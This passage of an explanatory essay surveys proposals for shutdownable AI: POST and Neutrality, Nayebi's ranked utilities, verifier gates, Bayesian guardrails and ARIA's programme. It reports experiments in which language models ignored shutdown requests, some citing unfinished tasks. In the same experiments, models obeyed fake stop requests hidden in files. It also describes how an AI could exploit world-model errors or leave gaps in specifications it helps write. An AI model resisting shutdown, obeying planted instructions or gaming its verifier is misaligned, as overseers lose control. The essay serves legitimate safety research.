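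Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies what he calls Neutrality: the agent never gives up anything to change the probabilities of different shutdown times. For example, the robot might have a 65 per cent chance of stopping early with 3 cups made and a 35 per cent chance of stopping late with 9. Tampering with the switch would change the chances to 25 and 75 per cent, but would take time, so the robot would make only 1 cup if it stopped early or 7 if it stopped late. Tampering raises the expected number of cups from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary robot would do it. A neutral robot wouldn't, because it would make fewer cups whether it stopped early or late.

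If a neutral robot could disable its off switch without losing anything, it might do so at random. The argument therefore works only if resisting shutdown always involves some loss for the robot.

Thorstad's main objection to POST is that it reduces performance, which he calls a safety tax. In a small grid, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five and lets the agent collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a POST agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer game would bring a thousand coins. Similarly, if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot has no reason to spend a minute recharging. The owner wants the robot to give up nothing to avoid being switched off, but the same indifference is a nuisance in other situations. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful, but he and his colleagues have not yet tested whether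 they are useful in the ordinary sense, which would count the extra coins.

### Five ranked utilities

Another possibility is to drop the assumption that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. Utilities without this assumption are called non-Archimedean. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game. Nayebi uses a practical approximation to non-Archimedean utilities in the most complete attempt so far to prove that an agent would be corrigible.

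Nayebi first proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five conditions of corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent maximises a single running total of reward. It can switch itself off and receive nothing from then on, or rewire itself so that every later reward is a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one. The reward function also wrongly gives positive scores to some catastrophic states. The agent refuses to switch off whenever it expects a positive reward from carrying on, and it rewires itself as soon as it can. In some environments, it also passes through a catastrophe to reach a large reward.

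This result applies to unrestricted rewards and depends heavily on its assumptions. The agent judges rewiring by the rewards it will get afterwards, like the hedonistic agents that Everitt and colleagues studied, whereas what they call a realistic agent would refuse to be rewired. Nayebi's own solution also produces a single number, by adding five utilities and weighting the more important ones heavily enough that the less important ones can never outweigh them.

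In the one-round version, the robot can act and disable the switch, wait for its owner's approval, or switch itself off. It can also send the owner a message. The table gives one set of weights that meets his conditions.

| Utility | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching off | 7 |
| Switch access | 0, minus any change in the predicted chance that the switch works | 5 |
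| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Caution | 0, minus the average change in chosen features of the world (here 0 or 1) | 3 |
| Task | Between −B and B (here B = 1) | 1 |

Writing α₁ to α₅ for the weights and *c* for the smallest caution penalty above zero, the conditions are that the weights decrease down the table and that

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ and α₄ > (2B/c)·α₅.

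The proof compares the worst outcome of doing the right thing with the best outcome of doing the wrong thing. If the robot waits, its worst possible total is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, which it gets if it lies, has a large impact and fails at its task. If it doesn't wait, its best possible total is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. So it always waits, however good the coffee would be. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and chooses a message with the smallest impact. The quality of its work affects its choice only among the options that remain.

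A robot with this design defers even if its owner is poorly informed or often wrong. The robot with the noisy espresso machine would ask before every action, and so would a robot whose owner was wrong half the time. Answering these requests takes up the owner's attention.

The theorem is less surprising than its length suggests, because the first utility rewards waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to derive deference from a robot's uncertainty about what people want, while Nayebi writes it into the goal and proves that nothing else in the goal can override it. The proof also assumes that waiting never damages the switch. But after waiting, the robot carries out its proposal if the owner approves, and an owner could approve drilling into a wall without knowing that the switch's cable runs behind it.

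Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results. Suppose an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the owner always approves the action without checking it. A perfectly corrigible robot will then do harm every time. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the owner switches the robot off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutting down at the start would do no harm on average.

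### How errors add up

A trained robot would have only approximate versions of these utilities and would not always find the best policy. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability of acting without approval, lying or making an avoidable impact is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × utility error),

where the Δs are the margins by which deference, truthfulness and caution win their comparisons. With the weights in the table, they are 1, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.001, the bound is about 1.2 per cent.

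Nayebi's abstract describes the utility error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. A low average error isn't enough, as with the robot that taped a photograph over its camera.

Nayebi extends the result to a series of T rounds, in which the robot may also build successors that inherit its five utilities. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before. The probability of any failure is then at most

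(total error relative to the margins) × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹).

The bound includes the second factor because a failure in a late round barely lowers the total the robot considers when planning in the first round. A planner that comes very close to the best possible total may therefore behave very badly in round ten. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* emphasises that the bound grows only linearly with the error. However, the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For γ = 1/3, the second factor is 29,524 after ten rounds.

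But the theorem may not apply when γ is 1/3. Each margin has to exceed everything the robot could gain in later rounds by breaking a rule now. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for any γ below 1/3 if the caution penalty is always 0 or 1. However, raising the weight on caution means raising the three weights above it, which increases what the robot could gain later. Once this increase is included, his inequalities have a solution only if γ is below 1/11. A robot with such a low γ values a cup of coffee in the next round at less than a tenth of a cup now. The second factor is then more than 2.5 billion after ten rounds, so a guarantee of 99 per cent would require the total error to be less than about four trillionths of the margins. Nayebi suggests capping rewards for more patient agents, but doesn't work out how this would affect the margins.

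The theorem's other two parts give little reassurance. One measures the owner's loss of control on a scale from 0 to 1, starting at 0. If the robot never fails, the probability that this number rises above λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For ten rounds, this bound still allows a 95 per cent chance of almost complete loss of control. The other part, on the benefit to people, requires the robot's average task utility in every round to be at least B, which is also the maximum, and even then it allows no error.

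### Whether the first priority crowds out the rest

In a discussion of Nayebi's summary, a commenter argued that an agent with ranked goals will in practice pursue only the first. Suppose the robot could spend today checking its circuits to make itself more likely to wait for approval tomorrow. If deference ranks first, even a one-in-a-billion improvement outweighs any amount of coffee the robot could make. It would turn to its second goal only when it was certain that nothing more could help the first.

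Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities are one-step tests. The robot fully satisfies the first by waiting now, regardless of what happens later, and can then pursue the others. Only the task utility depends on later steps. The commenter accepted that the formal design achieves this, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that plans ahead for its task while considering only the current step for safety.

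The reply fits the one-round theorem well, but it fits the many-round theorem less well because there the robot maximises the discounted sum of all five utilities, including deference in later rounds. A robot that judged safety one round at a time would also have a much better bound, since its risk over ten rounds would be at most ten times its risk in one. Proving that a trained network judges safety this way would require examining its internals.

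### What trained models do

Nayebi reports no experiments and writes that his results are not a "turn-key solution" for current language models. He suggests, for example, that developers could measure deference by the probability a model assigns to stopping, and truthfulness with factual tests. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) count only three shutdown proposals with experimental support. One is a family of learning algorithms that interruptions don't bias. Another, by Rubi Hudson, trains agents to act as if they could reject shutdown requests without penalty, but to accept them when they come.

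The third is POST, which Cullen and colleagues tested themselves. They had an agent repeat the same task many times, and each time it chose a shutdown time, they reduced the reward for choosing that time again. In small grids, agents trained this way chose between shutdown times at random. They also did 11 to 17 per cent better on new grids than ordinary agents, measured against the best possible score for the shutdown time they chose. The researchers had not expected this, and suspect the randomness kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

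The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also describes training four language models on multiple-choice questions about when to shut down, then testing them on a new kind of question, such as a choice between 5.1 and 5.5 cups. The table shows how often the models gave something up to influence their shutdown time. A neutral model would never do so.

| Model | Ordinary training (%) | POST training (%) |
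|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 |

The training moved all four models in the right direction, but each still paid in about two thirds of cases or more. The update replaced earlier figures that partly reflected the order of the answers. The theorem that POST implies Neutrality does not yet apply to these models, because they satisfy its conditions only roughly. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to satisfy POST reliably could be as hard as training it to have the right goals. Thornley expects training for POST to be easier, because anyone can see when an agent stopped.

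In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how seven widely used models respond when told to stop in the middle of a task. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming sessions and let the models check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the type of task. The highest failure rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. Some models gave the unfinished task as their reason. When a request mentioned that the task's token budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

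The designs in this section assume that the robot knows who is pressing the button. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, the share of genuine requests that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ignored on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23 per cent. They also hid fake requests in files that the models read while working. Fable 5 obeyed one of 32, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ignored far fewer genuine requests, obeyed 26. A signature solves only part of this problem. In the sessions recorded from real developers, 61 per cent of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the signature and found the request genuine.

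## Proofs about effects instead of goals

The corrigible designs all need a robot with a particular goal, and nobody yet knows how to train one reliably. The guaranteed safe AI that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed is based on another approach, which doesn't require proving anything about the robot's goal. The robot can have any goal, but its motors move only after a verifier has shown that the action it proposes is safe enough.

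### A gate on a DNA machine

Their examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. One concerns laboratory machines that make DNA to order. An AI system that designs medicines could send such a machine thousands of sequences a day, and a few of them might help someone make a pathogen.

The specification in this case is that the machine makes no sequence whose risk of harmful use exceeds a stated limit. The world model describes how molecular structures cause disease. The verifier uses this model to check whether each sequence's risk is below the limit, and the machine makes only the sequences that pass. The result is the same whether the AI ordered the sequence to cure people, to infect them or by mistake.

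Dalrymple and colleagues set three conditions for such a guarantee. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier has to produce a proof, a bound or something comparable. The world model has to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should overestimate the danger if possible.

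The condition on the world model can be easy or almost impossible to meet, depending on the specification. Suppose the machine must never make any stretch of DNA on an agreed list. A simple program can compare each order with the list, and AI systems can already prove such programs correct. The world model then has to describe only the machine. If it must instead never make anything that could cause an illness, the model has to describe the biology of everyone who might come into contact with the product.

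The paper places each component on its own scale by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows the bottom, a level near the middle and the top of each scale.

| Component | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
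| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few easily defined properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative result | A search that would eventually cover every input | A sound limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A single system can combine several levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for every action in the set. Suppose a hand can move at up to 2 metres a second, and the coffee robot needs 0.3 seconds to notice a moving hand and close the lid of its kettle. A hand can cover 60 centimetres in that time. If the robot opens the lid only when every hand is further away than that, nobody can reach into the boiling water,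 whatever they are trying to do, but the robot will often refuse to pour in a crowded kitchen.

The gate can also use evidence that arrives after the proof. A monitor compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a backup system if the two don't match. In a self-driving car, the backup has to bring the car to a safe stop, because switching off on a motorway would be dangerous. Permission to operate can expire, which allows the repeated short checks that Nayebi recommends.

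### Actions that carry their own proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro want the AI itself to supply the proof. They build on proof-carrying code, proposed by George Necula in the 1990s, in which a program comes with a proof that running it will meet a specification. They extend the idea to physical actions. Suppose the coffee robot sends a request to pour 200 millilitres into a cup that holds 250. It attaches a proof that an empty cup of that size won't overflow, and a chip in the pump checks the proof before the valve opens. The chip also needs a sensor reading that shows the cup is empty, so the guarantee depends on the sensor.

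Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provable contract" for the rules that such a chip enforces. A meta-contract governs who may change those rules and how, for example by a vote. They would put this hardware in drones, DNA machines and the chips that run AI, so that an attacker who got past one check would meet another. A chip that ran only code with a suitable proof would also stop somebody from running a downloaded open model after removing its safeguards.

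Their argument that this is the only path to controllable AI starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. Since real computers have finitely many states, they reason that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may well find out how. This is right for a finite machine that the theory describes completely. However, the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that there is a flaw. Their stronger point is that an adversary can fake evidence of safety but can't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

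### A limit on the probability of harm

A verifier may have to judge an action without knowing which world model is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a set of theories about the world, one of which is correct. Averaging the theories' estimates of a risk may hide a high estimate from the correct one. Always using the highest estimate can't underestimate the risk, but it lets even the most far-fetched theory block an action. They propose using the highest estimate from only the theories that remain plausible.

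Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as data arrive. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It estimates the risk as the highest probability of harm under any theory it has kept.

Suppose the robot wants to lift a kettle whose handle may be damaged, and α is 0.01.

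| Theory about the handle | Posterior probability | Fraction of running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.900 | 1 | 0 |
| Worn | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.02 |
| Cracked | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| Nearly broken off | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.9 |

The average risk is about 1.4 per cent. The guardrail drops only the last theory, so its estimate is 50 per cent. If the owner accepts risks of up to 5 per cent, a robot that uses the average lifts the kettle, but one with the guardrail doesn't.

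Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory. As long as the guardrail keeps the true theory, the true risk is never higher than the guardrail's estimate.

The proof starts from the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability doesn't rise on average. If this reciprocal were the price of a share, nobody could expect to profit by holding it. So the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, because otherwise a buyer who waited to sell at that price would expect a profit. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. That is more than α, and the running total can't exceed 1, so the theory keeps its veto.

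This theorem allows the data to change over time, as happens when a robot's actions affect what it sees. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, the true theory eventually becomes far more probable than its rivals. The guardrail can then rely on the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem for this case doesn't give the number of observations needed.

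Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero, that the guardrail can calculate the posterior probabilities, and that harm is an event that either happens or doesn't. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it also makes the guardrail more conservative. With a million equally likely theories and a δ of 1 per cent, α has to be below one in 100 million. Any theory with a posterior probability of at least α can then be enough to block an action.

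In an experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between ten levers to earn points, but an explosion killed it if a single reward was too high. The guardrail rejected nearly every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little, and it rejected so few when α was close to 1 that the agent often died. Even a guardrail that used the true theory did badly when it allowed actions with a 10 per cent risk of death. An agent that took such a risk on each of 25 turns would survive only about 7 per cent of the time.

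*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the theorem, raises the question of whether anybody can enforce the theorem's assumptions without presupposing the safety it is meant to establish. For example, the record of past harm may fit two theories, one that predicts when harm happens and another that predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, no amount of data favours one over the other. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α will probably keep both theories. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt to tamper. But that requires the true theory to define harm correctly.

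### When the model may be wrong

Suppose the DNA machine's makers prove that it will cause harm this year with probability at most one in a million if their world model is right. They think there is a 2 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. They know nothing about the risk in that case, so they have to allow for certain harm:

total risk ≤ 0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02000098.

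The guarantee therefore only limits the risk to about 2 per cent. Improving the proof's bound from one in a million to one in a billion would lower this limit by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, whereas halving the chance of a wrong model would halve it.

The actual risk may be much lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If it led to harm one time in a hundred, the total risk would be about 0.02 per cent. But the makers would need evidence for the one-in-a-hundred figure, and the proof can't supply it.

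Considering many theories doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the guardrail approves only actions with an estimated risk of at most one in a million, δ is 1 per cent, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the true theory isn't among those considered. The upper limit on the risk of an approved action is then about 3 per cent.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, doubts that proofs can guarantee this much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving his personal views, he argues that using a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He thinks that proving DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics add that even a perfect model of how viruses behave would be of little use without detailed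 measurements of the bodies they infect.

Omohundro has answered that designers can choose a system that is easy to verify. He also thinks current physics is adequate, because its theories cover everything that happens at the energies of ordinary life and engineers have reliable simplifications of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification require the system to stay within conditions where these theories are known to be accurate.

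A proof also doesn't have to simulate everything that will happen. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring, whose energy stays constant. Suppose the coffee robot carries its cups on a one-kilogram tray held by a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and the tray passes its resting point at 0.2 metres a second. Its energy is 0.02 joules, which is enough to stretch the spring by 2 centimetres. So the tray will never move more than 2 centimetres from its resting point unless something gives it more energy, and we can prove this without calculating its position at every moment.

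These answers are good for valves, locks and motors but much weaker for an epidemic or a conversation, where nobody knows of a conserved quantity that limits what can happen. Critics also made this point about neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail, but he wants to prove only that they stay within certain constraints.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying scenarios require an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If such an AI can exist, they argue, then so can a sufficiently accurate world model. But a verifier needs a model that covers every route to a disaster, and an AI might understand one route well enough to take it without anybody having such a model. Even if the AI did have one, people might not be able to read it.

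Their suggestion to include uncertainty in the world model is more convincing. It makes the guarantee weaker when people know less, and an accurate limit of 2 per cent is more useful than a false limit of one in a million. Whether 2 per cent is acceptable depends on what could go wrong.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

A good world model doesn't help if nobody can define what the system must avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague concept with disputed cases. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether its advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. Its makers could forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would have to find out what it believes. They could instead use a measurable proxy, such as complaints from users, but the chatbot could probably find ways to avoid complaints while still giving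 harmful advice.

They propose several ways round this. A specification can be stricter than necessary, for instance by requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence anything outside its task. It can also describe the whole system rather than each part. A collision, for example, is fairly easy to define formally, whereas nobody can formally define what it means for a car's cameras to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Finally, a specification should be possible to satisfy completely. A robot can fully satisfy "spill coffee on at most one day in a thousand", while "spill as little as possible" may push it towards ever stranger precautions.

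Tegmark and Omohundro propose beginning with properties that are already easy to state, before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". One such property is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add the examples of DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

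Each of these narrow guarantees would be worth having, but together they would still leave gaps. Secure computers and DNA machines would not stop an AI from persuading people to help it, or from using equipment without such protections. Tegmark and Omohundro want global standards for powerful hardware to close some of these gaps. Omohundro has acknowledged that the most dangerous period would be the one before all infrastructure is proved secure.

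### Whether proved systems can compete

Hatfield-Dodds also expects developers to prefer systems without proofs, because explicit, provable software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He argues that AI wouldn't stay restricted to building such software. If a program can recommend the best action as a series of commands for a robot, anybody can turn it into an agent by adding a simple loop.

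Tegmark and Omohundro accept that neural networks are better than ordinary code at learning. A network can improve through many small adjustments to its weights, whereas a search through all possible programs cannot proceed by small improvements. But once training has found a good method, they argue, ordinary code should be able to carry it out just as efficiently. They would use AI to extract the method from the network and rewrite it as provable code.

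That is plausible for a navigation rule or a sorting method. For a large language model, it requires a nearly complete account of how the network works, which Anthropic's interpretability team has found difficult to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as the systems they want to control, in which case the method would not be available before such capable systems exist.

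The gate that Dalrymple and colleagues describe avoids this difficulty because the verifier checks the network's proposals, so the network itself doesn't have to change. They compare the task to chess, whose rules are much simpler than any program that plays it well. A referee who checks each move can stop a chess program from making an illegal one, even if nobody understands the program. They also expect checking to take less work over time, since developers could reuse existing specifications for each new system, whereas they would have to repeat a thorough set of tests every time.

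Whether the gate is practical depends largely on how many good actions it rejects. A robot that won't pour when anybody is within 60 centimetres will lose customers to one that will. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but he objects to treating it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

### Four conditions that remain

Suppose the makers of the DNA machine overcome all these difficulties and obtain their proof. Kang and Kim list four conditions that still have to hold before the proof shows that the machine in the laboratory is safe:

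1. The verifier is sound, so that it accepts only genuine proofs.
2. The theory in which the proof is written is consistent.
3. The mathematical definitions express what people mean by safety. For the DNA machine, this means that the list contains the right sequences.
4. The schema, which links each symbol in the model to something in the world, fits the machine in use.

The proof doesn't establish any of these conditions. Every machine-checked proof depends on the first two, and the errors in Lean show that the first can fail. The third is a matter of judgement, but many machines can share the same definitions.

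The schema must be checked again for every machine. Suppose the model treats the order form as the machine's only input, but the real machine also accepts software updates over the internet. An attacker could send a false update even if the proof has no errors, because the proof is about a machine that receives only order forms. A theorem about prime numbers doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on a model of a physical machine. Kang and Kim point out that any adversaries will test the schema on the machine itself.

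### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to its web page. Dalrymple led the programme at first. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in fields such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper that checks its proposals.

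The programme changed course in November 2025. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's tools. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway, so he would more likely than not have picked no team.

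ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into a broader set of tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA said the physical-systems projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI to the public than general-purpose chat, but that rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

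Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She wrote that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, both because of the speed of progress and because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

The second thesis concerns guarantees for what AI produces, including code, chip designs, cryptographic components and control systems. There is a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which software with proofs withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs on that scale took people a lot of work, which Ammann expects AI to reduce. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now have.

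The programme is also meant to cover physical systems that a neural network controls. One method is to look for a certificate, which can be a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. If the number starts below 1, no step can raise it, and every dangerous state has a number above 1, then staying below 1 is an invariant, like keeping the gripper 20 centimetres from the switch. Under the programme, AI would search for these functions.

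ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI and the politics around it, neither of which is evidence that a gatekeeper would fail technically. But a gatekeeper protects people only from the systems whose developers install it. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now puts more of its effort into strengthening what an AI without a gatekeeper might attack.

### Which claims about goals return

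If the gate works, the coffee robot's makers don't have to prove several claims about its goal. Even if its goal is secretly to fill teapots, the robot can do only what the verifier approves, so the content of its goal matters much less. The goal doesn't have to stay the same through updates either, because the verifier applies the same rules to the new version's proposed actions. And if the gate blocks every action that would disable the off-switch, the makers don't have to show that the robot has no reason to disable it.

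All of this depends on the verifier, the world model and the specification being good enough, and the robot's goal matters again where they aren't. Suppose the world model is wrong about one plan in 10,000. A robot that chose plans without regard to such errors would propose one of those plans about once in 10,000 proposals. A robot that could search for an error that helped it achieve its goal might propose such a plan on the first day. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, since an agent may learn to find loopholes in whatever estimates its risk. A 2 per cent chance that the model has a flaw is therefore much more worrying if the AI would look for it.

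The problem of choosing good goals also arises in writing the specification. The specification at the top of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale includes everything people might want, which is at least as hard to write down as a good final goal for the robot. They also consider requiring an AI to be provably beneficial to the person it works with, as in Russell's assistance game. Somebody would then have to decide what benefits that person, and the ambiguities in inferring preferences from behaviour would apply as before. A narrow specification avoids this but lets the robot choose among all the actions it permits. If the kitchen rules cover only burns, spills and the off-switch, the robot may still use a month's supply of coffee in one morning.

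AI is likely to help write these specifications. Even Tegmark and Omohundro, who want people to stay in charge of the specifications, would use advanced AI to help check that nothing is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates give different answers. If the robot whose goal is to fill teapots helps to draft the kitchen rules, it could leave out any limit on teapots. The verifier would then accept valid proofs that filling them all is allowed. The owner would probably notice the omission in a page of rules, but might miss it in a thousand pages, especially if the robot also chose which examples the owner saw. A second AI could look for gaps, but that helps only if its own goals don't favour leaving the same gap open.

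Ammann recognises that as AI takes over the proofs, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. Her programme is developing ways for people to examine both. She also writes that how much the programme can gain from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

Using an AI without trusting it is easier when it writes proofs than when it helps to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proof-writing AI that would learn only from mathematics and computer science and interact only with a proof checker, so it would know little about the outside world and have few ways to affect it. An AI that helps to define harm needs to know a great deal about people and what hurts them, and it could use that knowledge to hide a gap in the definition.
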